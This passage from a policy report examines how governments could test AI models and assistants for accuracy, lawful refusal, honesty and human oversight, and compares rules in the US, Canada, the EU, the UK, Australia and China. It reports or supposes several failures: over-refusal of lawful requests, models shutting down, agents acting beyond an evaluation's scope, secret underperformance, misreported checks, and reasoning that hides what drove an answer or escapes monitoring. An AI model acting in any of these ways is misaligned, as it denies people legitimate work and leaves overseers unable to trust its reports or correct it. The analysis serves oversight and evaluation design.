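In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a different limit, that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for ask them to. The agents would follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Nobody would have to translate those laws into code, because language models can already read and reason about legal texts. The paper calls an agent that is loyal to its user but willing to break the law an "AI henchman".

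The proposal leaves elected governments, including legislatures, to set the limits. An official who orders something illegal is defying limits that elected representatives set. Governments have always depended on employees to carry out orders, and some employees refuse illegal ones. Replacing them with compliant software would remove that check without a vote.

The department's position in the Anthropic dispute is part of a reply. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department's "principle of all lawful use cases", which leaves questions of legality to the department's own officials. Hegseth also raised the prospect that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, which the D.C. Circuit called "deeply sobering". A model may not know about a secret authorization that makes a strange order legal. An enemy could also plant text that makes a lawful operation look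 like a crime.

The developer of a law-following AI trains the model's understanding of the law, so a vendor with strong views on surveillance could produce a model that treats a great deal of surveillance as illegal. The vendor would then, in effect, have a private veto again. This is a good reason to confine refusals to clear violations and to let the government test the model's legal judgment in advance. But it doesn't justify wanting a model that will help with anything, because a vendor's opinions matter least when the violation is clearest.

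### What a test of refusals would measure

A useful test would measure the share of proper requests that the model declines (wrongful refusal) and the share of improper requests that it carries out (wrongful compliance). The housing agency's lawyers would write requests of both kinds and agree on the right response to each. They should include proper requests that sound alarming, such as a fraud investigator's question about how people forge pay stubs.

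A model with low error rates can still look broken to its users. Suppose staff make 100,000 requests a year, 50 of them unlawful, and the model refuses 90% of the unlawful requests and 0.5% of the rest. It will correctly refuse 45 requests and wrongly refuse about 500, so about 92% of its refusals will be mistakes. Staff will probably complain, and an agency that listens only to complaints will ask the vendor to remove the refusals, including the 45 correct ones. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each refusal could instead review the whole year's refusals in about 45 hours.

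How cautious the model should be depends on what each error costs. Let *q* be the probability that a request is unlawful, *C* the harm from carrying out an unlawful request and *R* the harm from refusing a lawful one. If the model can only comply or refuse, refusing does less expected harm when:

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *C*)

If wrongful compliance does 99 times as much harm as wrongful refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance that a request is illegal exceeds 1%. If the two are equally harmful, it should refuse only above 50%. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal usually just delays a caseworker, but in missile defense it could lead to deaths. This difference supports the department's objection to a vendor setting one threshold for everybody. When there is time, the model can also ask a human first, which changes the calculation.

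Testers should check the model's actions as well as its answers, because a model that can explain why an order is illegal may still follow it, as the Mythos 5 simulations suggest. When the model agrees to a task, testers also need to check the quality of its work. Otherwise they would count a model that secretly underperforms as compliant.

US agencies already have tests that cover parts of this. Paired prompts can reveal politically one-sided refusals. The department's trials of new Claude versions could reveal wrongful refusals if they include the right prompts. Jailbreak tests measure one kind of wrongful compliance, but an official with a valid login may not need a jailbreak to get help with an unlawful task. Neither OMB's memoranda nor the Pentagon's manual specifically requires testing how a model responds when such an official asks directly. GSA's clause would let an agency run that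 test under its power to assess "other factors".

A test of refusals needs to include unlawful requests. All 300 of the housing agency's closed cases are proper requests, so every refusal counts as a failure, and an assistant that would comply with any request, lawful or not, gets a perfect score for refusals. Adding 100 unlawful requests would correct this, and the agency's lawyers could write them in perhaps a few days.

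## Human oversight and how it could be tested

Rules on government AI use the term "human oversight" for three different arrangements. In the first, the model flags a doubtful request and waits for a person, such as a lawyer, to review it, which is only as safe as the review. In the second, a person can interrupt the system while it works. In the third, the system keeps a record from which somebody can later reconstruct what it did. An agency can have any of the three without the others, and oversight can still fail with all three.

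### Approving, interrupting and reconstructing

Human approval failed to prevent a mistake on March 23, 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had wrongly classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's crew made the decision to fire, but they had little to go on besides the system's classification.

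Being able to interrupt a system helps only once somebody notices a problem. AISI's staff presumably could have stopped their cyber evaluation in July 2026, but they took about three days to spot that agents were acting outside it. If the housing assistant started closing 40 applications an hour at 6 p.m. on a Friday and a supervisor noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, it would have closed 2,520 by then. Taking another ten minutes to find the off switch would add only about seven more, so an alarm that works at weekends would help far more than a faster switch.

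A complete record can still be read too late to prevent harm. The assistant's log might show that it used last year's income table to draft a denial. If nobody opens the log until the family appeals five months later, the agency can explain the mistake precisely, but the family may already have lost the apartment. If the family never appeals, probably nobody will open the log.

### What the civilian rules require

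An agency could meet the human-oversight practice in OMB's memorandum M-25-21 by having a caseworker sign every draft or by letting a supervisor switch the assistant off. The memorandum doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case, and no agency has to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

GSA has been more specific, mostly about recording what a system does. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that used reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps also had to summarize what happened between input and output. The June draft kept this duty and, according to Jenner & Block, required a model to be able to summarize its reasoning in an auditable form. The final clause requires less, judging by Zava's account of its requirements for agentic systems.

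| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Summary of actions and decision points | Summary of recorded intermediate actions |
| Choice of model for each step | The choice and its rationale | The choice |
| Sources | Direct links and relevant excerpts | Retrieval sources |
| Where it appears | The output, an audit trail and, where applicable, the user interface | A documented programming interface, including an administrative audit trail |
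| If the system lacks the function | No exception | Best-effort development and an interim substitute |

The final clause also covers access by human reviewers. In it, GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". GSA was right to add that warning, because a caseworker could easily mistake a tidy list of steps for the reasons behind a decision.

A list of a model's actions can be better evidence than the model's explanation of them. If the surrounding software records each file as the model opens it, the model can't add a bank statement to the list by claiming to have read it. But the duty to hand over records covers only functions that the system "performs and records", in Zava's paraphrase, so a contractor whose product records less has less to hand over. Zava advises buyers to pull one summary during the pilot and check what is missing.

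GSA probably had practical reasons to retreat. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors integrate or use somebody else's model, so they can't compel its developer to disclose intermediate steps and depend on the developer for audit logs. The association asked for a safe harbor for contractors whose supplier refuses to cooperate. That would be fair to integrators, but caseworkers would still have the same gap in the record.

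Under the final clause, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how an agency configures the model, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency that leaves logging switched off could therefore lose its record even if the contractor complies with the clause.

Will reported that the agency has a legal right to suspend a model at any time. To use that right, the agency needs someone on duty who knows how to suspend the model and is allowed to do so without first calling a contracting officer.

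GSA's right to test the model doesn't solve this either, because it allows automated assessments, which can't measure whether a tired caseworker notices a wrong income limit. But an agency doesn't need a vendor's permission to test its own caseworkers, so it could start with the staff and software it already has.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department rewrote in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. The department says that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. For example, a ship's captain can exercise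 judgment by deciding when to turn on a gun that shoots down missiles, without approving each shot.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need two high-level reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before troops receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment and whether the testing plans are adequate.

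Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including operator-supervised defenses that protect bases or ships from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base, even though the Patriot is one of the best-known examples of failed oversight. The exemption makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but that is also when a crew has the least chance to correct the machine. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

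All these weapons still need realistic developmental and operational tests, including against enemies who adapt. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After software changes, testers check that the weapon's safety features still work.

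Testers could assess oversight with a real crew, for instance by feeding the system false targets and counting how many the crew rejects. But the directive sets no minimum rejection rate, so a program could in principle pass with a crew that accepted nearly every target, if senior officials judged the design appropriate. The directive probably wouldn't cover a language model that only suggests targets, because the model isn't a weapon.

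The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but the defense act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days.

The Pentagon's manual on testing AI comes closer to testing oversight than the directive does, because it has testers assess whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react to it. But the manual excludes generative AI. For language models, the US rules require oversight but don't require anyone to measure how well it works.

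### Testing reviewers with planted errors

For years, the Transportation Security Administration has tested airport screeners by inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag and recording whether the screener spots it. An agency could test the people who review an AI model's drafts in the same way, by inserting errors and recording whether the reviewers catch them.

Suppose the housing agency gives its caseworkers 1,200 drafts, 60 with planted errors and the rest correct. The planted errors are wrong income limits, overlooked documents, and claims to have checked bank statements that aren't in the file. Caseworkers know the agency runs such tests but not which drafts are fake. The system holds back the planted decisions after a caseworker signs, so no applicant receives a wrong one. The agency shouldn't punish anyone over the results, because frightened caseworkers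 would flag everything.

Caseworkers catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%. With a sample this small, their true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%. They also wrongly change 23 of the 1,140 correct drafts, about 2%, which matters more than it seems. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct drafts that they spoil. The share of wrong decisions after review is:

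*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the error rate to 3.4%. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewers raise the error rate to 2.3%. With these figures, review reduces total errors only when more than about 2.8% of drafts are wrong. An agency might still want the review, since a reviewer could prevent several wrongful denials while introducing a few wrongful approvals, but it should be aware of this tradeoff.

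The test can also make reviewers look better than they are if planted errors are more common than real ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Caseworkers may similarly be less alert when errors are rare. If the real error rate is 1%, the agency should plant errors at about that rate. A test with 60 planted errors would then need 6,000 drafts, which would take a caseworker who signs 200 a day 30 working days.

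The agency could test whether the assistant's drafts mislead caseworkers by randomly giving them some files with a correct draft, some with a wrong one and some with none. If they decide 90% of files correctly without a draft but only 60% when the draft is wrong, the wrong drafts are causing them to make mistakes.

The other forms of oversight need different tests. The agency could test interruption by triggering a harmless fault at a random hour, including at weekends, and timing how long staff take to notice it, stop the assistant and resume work by hand. It could test the record by giving ten old decisions to an auditor who wasn't involved in them and asking which documents and which version of the rules the assistant used. The agency would check the answers against a separate copy it kept.

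### How far people trust a machine's advice

Automation bias is excess trust in a machine's advice. The size of the effect varies enormously between experiments, partly because researchers measure different things.

One of the largest effects appeared among doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

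The best evidence on officials comes from *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They were no more likely to follow it when it was attributed to the algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias. But this comparison couldn't show whether participants trusted both sources too much. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits.

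*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries did a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Short introductory training could therefore make some staff trust an assistant more than they should, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

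Reviewers may also fail to correct a biased system. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first, so some may have noticed the bias and gone along with it.

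None of these experiments used a fluent draft from a language model, complete with reasons and citations. Such a draft might be more persuasive than a bare score, or its reasons might make mistakes easier to spot. Because the results depend so much on the task, the housing agency needs to measure its own catch rate rather than take one from these experiments.

### Does written reasoning show how a model decided?

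Many language models write out steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If these steps reliably showed how the model reached its answer, a reviewer could check its reasoning by reading them.

Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and, when a model changed its answer to match a hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that prompted it.

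Models can also reach correct answers despite errors in their written steps, as two research groups cited in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found. The housing assistant might write that $41,000 plus $6,000 is $45,000, then correctly conclude that the household is over a $46,000 limit. It can't have based that conclusion on the sum it wrote. The paper argues that such mismatches are systematic.

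The hint test no longer works well, because newer models mostly ignore the hints. Anthropic stopped using its version of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. A better result on the hint test may therefore mean only that the model ignored the hints.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer learn a model's criteria and so predict what it will do in related cases. They measure the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanations remove. If an observer predicts 70% of a model's decisions correctly without its explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the mistakes. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models' explanations help with prediction.

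This is compatible with the evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because an explanation can be informative on average and still leave out the reason that mattered in a particular case. Being informative on average is not much help to a caseworker deciding whether to sign one family's denial.

An agency can test individual explanations without access to the model's parameters. Suppose the assistant denies a claim and gives income as the only reason. Testers copy the file, lower the income to well under the limit, and run the copy several times. If the assistant keeps denying the claim, income wasn't the only reason.

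Reading a model's reasoning is also likely to become less informative. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their visible reasoning shows. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, when the model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, better models will tend to do more reasoning that people can't read.

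AISI also thinks that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so it is still worth reading. Reviewers should give more weight to bad signs than to good ones. If the assistant writes that it will close applications to shorten the queue, the agency has an excellent reason to stop it, but finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the assistant is safe.

### Can a reviewer make tests of the model unnecessary?

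If a caseworker checks every output before it takes effect, has the time and authority to reject it, and notices bad work whatever its cause, the caseworker will prevent the harm regardless of what the model represents internally or what goal it pursues. An official who assumes this might see little point in testing the model for honesty or goal robustness.

Whether a person checks everything a model does depends on what the model can do without approval. No reviewer approved Mythos 5's attack on a software project beforehand, and nobody could approve every step that the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil take. Agencies could withhold permission to act without approval. If the housing assistant can only write drafts, every draft reaches a caseworker, and for a simple drafting tool like this, that removes much of the need to test for overreach. But the caseworker sees only what the assistant includes.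 If it leaves an applicant's disability out of a summary, nothing in the summary would alert the caseworker to the omission.

Time and authority are easier to provide. A caseworker who signs 200 drafts a day can't review them properly, but the agency could allow 12 minutes for each and expect 40 a day. If writing a decision from scratch takes 40 minutes, the assistant still saves 28 minutes. But managers usually buy such tools to save as much time as possible, and a reviewer who rejects many drafts looks slow. An official who relies on this argument should therefore be willing to commit to the 12 minutes in writing and keep to them when the queue grows.

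The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a competent reviewer will notice bad work. Reviewers do catch many ordinary errors, including kinds that no tester thought of, without needing a theory of the model's motives. That is an advantage over tests of honesty, which are still immature. But reviewers decide what to check partly from what the model tells them, so a model that misreports its work weakens the review that was supposed to make its honesty irrelevant. For example, a caseworker who catches 70% of ordinary errors might open only one in ten of the bank statements that an assistant says it has checked, and so would catch at most about 10% of the false reports.

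The defender's best option is to have caseworkers decide a random sample of files without seeing the assistant's draft, so that false reports can't influence them. If dishonest reporting leads to a wrong decision in 2% of files, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 18% if only 0.1% of files are affected. At 40 minutes a file, the sample would take one caseworker about 17 working days.

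This would be worthwhile, but the agency would then be testing the model. It would learn more from the same work if it chose some files in which the assistant has a reason to misreport, since a random sample may contain very few.

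## Impact assessments and assurance outside the United States

Canada, Australia and the European Union build their rules for government AI around impact assessments, which are structured judgments of who a system could harm and how. Officials can write one before any software exists. British defense scientists instead favor the assurance case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes it as a way to organize evidence about a product and its development "into a logical structure".

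Neither document is a test, because a test produces observations that can surprise the people who run it. Running 300 files through the housing assistant can reveal that it misreads handwritten forms, which no one would learn by thinking about who might lose a home. An impact assessment should identify problems that the test would miss, such as a wrongly denied family having nowhere to appeal.

An assurance case uses test results as evidence. A short one for the housing assistant might look like this:

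| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts are accurate enough | 285 of 300 closed cases correct | The vendor has since replaced the model |
| The assistant can't close applications | Its account has no access to that function | Someone could restore the access |
| Caseworkers catch most bad drafts | They caught 42 of 60 planted errors | They decide what to recheck from the assistant's own reports |
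| The assistant reports its checks truthfully | None | Nobody has tested it |

An official with a checklist for accuracy, security and privacy might never notice that nobody had tested the assistant's honesty. The case exposes this gap, because the claim about caseworkers depends on the assistant's honesty.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada has the most mechanical procedure. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a federal department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Of the risk points, 55 are for questions about data and 52 for questions about effects on people and the environment. If the mitigation score is at least 62 points (80% of the maximum), the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage, determines the impact level.

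The level then determines what the department must do under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table is based on the directive's 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | None |
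| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At Levels II to IV, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The testing requirements are the same from Level I to Level IV, so the table omits them. Every department must develop processes to test the data and model for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair, and to monitor results afterwards. The directive sets no minimum accuracy at any level.

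The scoring has some odd effects. Suppose a project has 99 risk points, or 59% of 169, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there. One more point earns the full deduction, which brings the score down to 84, or just under 50%, and the project drops to Level II. A human then no longer has to make the final decision. (This assumes that the percentage is the final score divided by 169, which the tool's instructions imply but don't state.)

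A project can also be assigned too low a level when the department doesn't know some of the answers, because the instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. For example, a project that should score 90 points belongs at Level III, but if its team can't answer questions worth six of those points, it scores 84 and is placed at Level II.

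Canada's rules cover more uses than those of the United States, at least in civilian offices. US agencies can avoid the high-impact rules by arguing that an AI's output isn't the principal basis for a decision. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that helps an officer at any point in an administrative decision, even if it only summarizes a client's information. The directive would clearly cover the housing assistant, even if a caseworker signed the decision. It applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the armed forces, the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems.

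### A pay assistant at Level II

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which runs the federal payroll, has a large backlog of pay problems from a failed payroll system called Phoenix. It designed an AI assistant that gathers data on a case, compares it with pay rules and recommends what to do. A compensation agent then makes the decision. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* lists the points for each answer:

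| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The project is under intense public scrutiny | 3 |
| The clients are particularly vulnerable | 3 |
| It needs new policy authority | 2 |
| The system supports an officer's decision | 2 |
| It makes assessments that take judgment or discretion | 4 |
| Effects are likely reversible, and brief | 3 |
| Effects on rights, equality, income and the environment are small | 4 |
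| Effects on health and well-being are moderate | 2 |

These answers add up to 23 points. Later questions, beginning with those about data, brought the risk score to 54. The department scored 38 for mitigation, which earned the 15% deduction and reduced the risk score to 46, or Level II. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. On the current one, 38 mitigation points would be 49% of the maximum, too low for a deduction, though 54 risk points would still put the project in Level II.

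PSPC therefore had to either consult one expert or publish the specifications. It also had to analyze effects by gender and other identity factors, tell clients that it uses the system, explain any denial and document how the assistant works. It did not need special approval or a human to make the decisions, though it chose to have a human make them.

Some of PSPC's answers are weak. It rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as "little to no impact", although the system advises on people's pay. It cited cost savings and faster service to explain this rating, but didn't address what happens to an employee whose pay is wrong. It justified the health rating by saying the assistant would relieve compensation agents of dull work. A few more points wouldn't have changed the impact level, but the department seems to have assessed the effects on its own staff when it should have considered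 the people they pay.

PSPC also reported that the assistant had cut the time agents spent on one type of case by an average of 22%, but this figure measures only speed. The assistant lists the steps behind each recommendation so that agents can check for errors, but none of the answers about those steps describes a test of whether the list is true.

A lower score brings far fewer duties. A machine-learning model for the employment insurance workload scored 30, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it in Level I, which requires no peer review or notice to clients.

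### What a Canadian reviewer checks

Peer reviewers mostly study documents. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has them validate the department's answers, look for bias tests and evidence that the system works, and confirm that it has security approval. They should have access to the model "where possible", but they can assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers need about five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. The department must publish the review or a summary before launch.

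This review could catch PSPC's thin answer about economic effects. It would probably not reveal that a model misreports its checks, unless the reviewer chose to run the model.

Reviewers are also allowed to work for the same government as the system's owner. For example, the data science team at Global Affairs Canada reviewed a model that helps decide who is eligible for a work permit, according to the *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* from IRCC, the immigration department. Government reviewers may get access more easily than outsiders, but the guide warns that two departments reviewing each other's work could look biased.

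A department can test more than it is required to. Veterans Affairs Canada, for example, has an AI tool that summarizes disability claims, which can include hundreds of pages of medical records. The department compared decisions that staff made with and without the summaries and reports that the test was successful, though it gives no figures. Comparing decisions is a much better test than scoring the summaries alone, because it measures how the summaries affect decisions.

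Staff can approve a claim from the summary alone. Otherwise, they must read the whole file before deciding. This protects veterans if the summary omits an injury, but offers little protection if it invents a diagnosis, because staff might approve the claim before anyone opens the records. The summaries do link to the original documents, according to Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), so an official could check the diagnosis in a minute or two.

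The 2023 text of Canada's directive also has an unusual rule that departments licensing proprietary software must receive and safeguard every released version. Under this rule, a housing office could have kept its old model when the vendor retired it. But developers of leading language models rarely hand over copies, so the rule would be very hard to apply to them. The directive also gives the government a narrower right to test such software than GSA's clause does, covering specific audits, investigations and legal proceedings rather than testing at any time.

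### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves most testing to the provider, the company or public body that develops a system or has it developed. It classifies AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so the housing assistant would almost certainly qualify. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. For a benefits system, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. A housing office would therefore receive an accuracy figure from a test that the vendor designed and scored.

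As a deployer, the office would have duties of its own:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and give the job of oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights.
- It must register its use in an EU database and may not use a high-risk system that the provider should have registered but hasn't.
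- It must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use.

The assessment describes how and how often the office will use the system, who could be affected, what specific harm they might suffer, who oversees the system, and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The office doesn't have to run the system to complete the assessment, and in similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. It sends the results to a national regulator.

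The Act is more specific than US rules about what makes oversight possible. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret and override its output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. But no office has to measure how many errors its overseers catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in EU institutions, published a report in September 2025 on common flawed assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

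The Act does not usually classify general chatbots as high-risk. But if an office starts using one to decide who gets benefits, it can legally become the system's provider and have to test it. Few caseworkers who paste an application into a chatbot will know this. The Act does not cover military and national security uses.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, according to Cooley. For the uses that matter most to public offices, such as benefits, policing and migration, the duties now start on December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that other high-risk deadlines moved to 2028. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance.

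In the meantime, public buyers can demand more by contract. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published voluntary model clauses for AI, based on a contract written by the city of Amsterdam. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers all others. The clauses turn many of the Act's duties into promises to the buyer and let the buyer audit the supplier, but the parties have to set the required accuracy themselves in an annex.

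### British guidance and defense rules

The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for civil servants. It advises them to keep "meaningful human control" at the right stages, test a product fully before deployment and check it regularly afterwards. Procurement guidelines from 2020 recommend an impact assessment from the outset and warn against systems that nobody can explain. A later procurement notice suggests questions that buyers can ask suppliers about their use of AI. All three documents offer sensible guidance, but they set no pass mark and no penalty for an office that skips the test.

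The armed forces have stricter rules. The Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) governs how the ministry develops and uses AI. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers quality, safety, security and assurance, according to the summary *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

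The ministry's 2022 statement of the reliability principle comes close to covering goal robustness. It requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must review and test those limits, particularly when it puts a system into a new context. A tester could easily take this as a reason to check whether an assistant keeps to its task when the workload triples. The principles don't mention whether a model reports truthfully on its own work, though the "understanding" principle arguably depends on truthful reporting.

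The directive also requires suitably qualified staff who understand a system's behavior and limits, according to *Principles into Practice*, a discussion card for defense AI teams. This requirement covers staff training and does not measure how well staff catch mistakes.

The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from the same project. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence's AI center published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. The ministry has also appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers and described their work in a report.

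### Australia's new policy

Australia released version 2.0 of its policy on AI in government on December 2, 2025, along with an impact assessment tool and procurement guidance (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The first new duty took effect on June 15, 2026, and the rest take effect in December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), so most of the policy is too new to judge.

Agencies must assess every use within the policy's scope, but early experiments are exempt if they don't create security or privacy risks. A high-risk use needs a designated board or senior executive to govern it, an annual review and a report to the Digital Transformation Agency on the remaining risks, according to ACS (2025), an association of IT professionals. Reporting to a central body is useful because somebody outside the agency can see which risks it accepted.

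The assessment has 12 sections and is meant to compare a use of AI with Australia's AI Ethics Principles, according to guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency (2025). One principle is that AI systems should reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose. This could cover an assistant that closes applications without permission, but an official can answer it by describing safeguards. In a disclaimer, the Digital Transformation Agency warns agencies not to treat the tool as authorizing a proposed use. OMB similarly separates accepting an AI's risks from authorizing its system.

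A separate technical standard, released in 2025, covers testing more directly. It sets requirements and recommendations for each stage of a system's life, including evaluation before deployment. The official responsible for the standard called its approach "flexible", according to RIMPA (2025), an association of records managers. An agency could use the standard to design a rigorous test, but this flexibility also lets the agency decide how rigorous the test should be.

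### China's rules for language models in government

China has published rules specifically for language models in government offices, which the other governments covered here mostly lack. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's economic planning agency jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) as a "basic reference", so the document is closer to the British Playbook than to a statute.

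For common jobs such as answering questions and drafting documents, offices should use only market-tested models that the developer has filed with regulators. County governments should generally use the models that higher-level governments have chosen instead of building their own. Before launch, offices should test the model's algorithms, outputs, functions, configuration and connected data, and look for security weaknesses. They should then monitor its accuracy and regularly audit its logs.

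Under the guidelines, models should keep a "supportive" role. To prevent hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and keep outputs within the office's "business scope", the guidelines suggest human review, automatic screening or comparing the answers of several models. Keeping outputs within scope is a modest form of goal robustness. But the guidelines also encourage offices to explore AI agents, and a limit on outputs wouldn't clearly cover an agent that gives proper answers while taking unapproved actions.

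A model can also match an approved source and still be dishonest. The guidelines require offices that offer models to the public to follow China's rules on generative AI, which include upholding "core socialist values". A model trained to repeat an official position that it internally represents as false would be dishonest, but it could comply fully with these rules.

At least one city, Shenzhen, has set numerical targets. The municipal government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, a list of AI products it wants, calls for a public service assistant that answers more than 90% of questions accurately, earns favorable ratings from more than 90% of users and recognizes at least 95% of requests. The accuracy target would still allow nearly 100,000 wrong answers in a million, but officials can tell whether a product has failed to meet it, which isn't true of most of the rules above. The city also offers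 developers up to 5 million yuan for products in use, and its *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025) accepts performance and security test reports and reports from users as evidence.

### Test or declaration?

| Government | Accuracy | Honesty | Goal robustness | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
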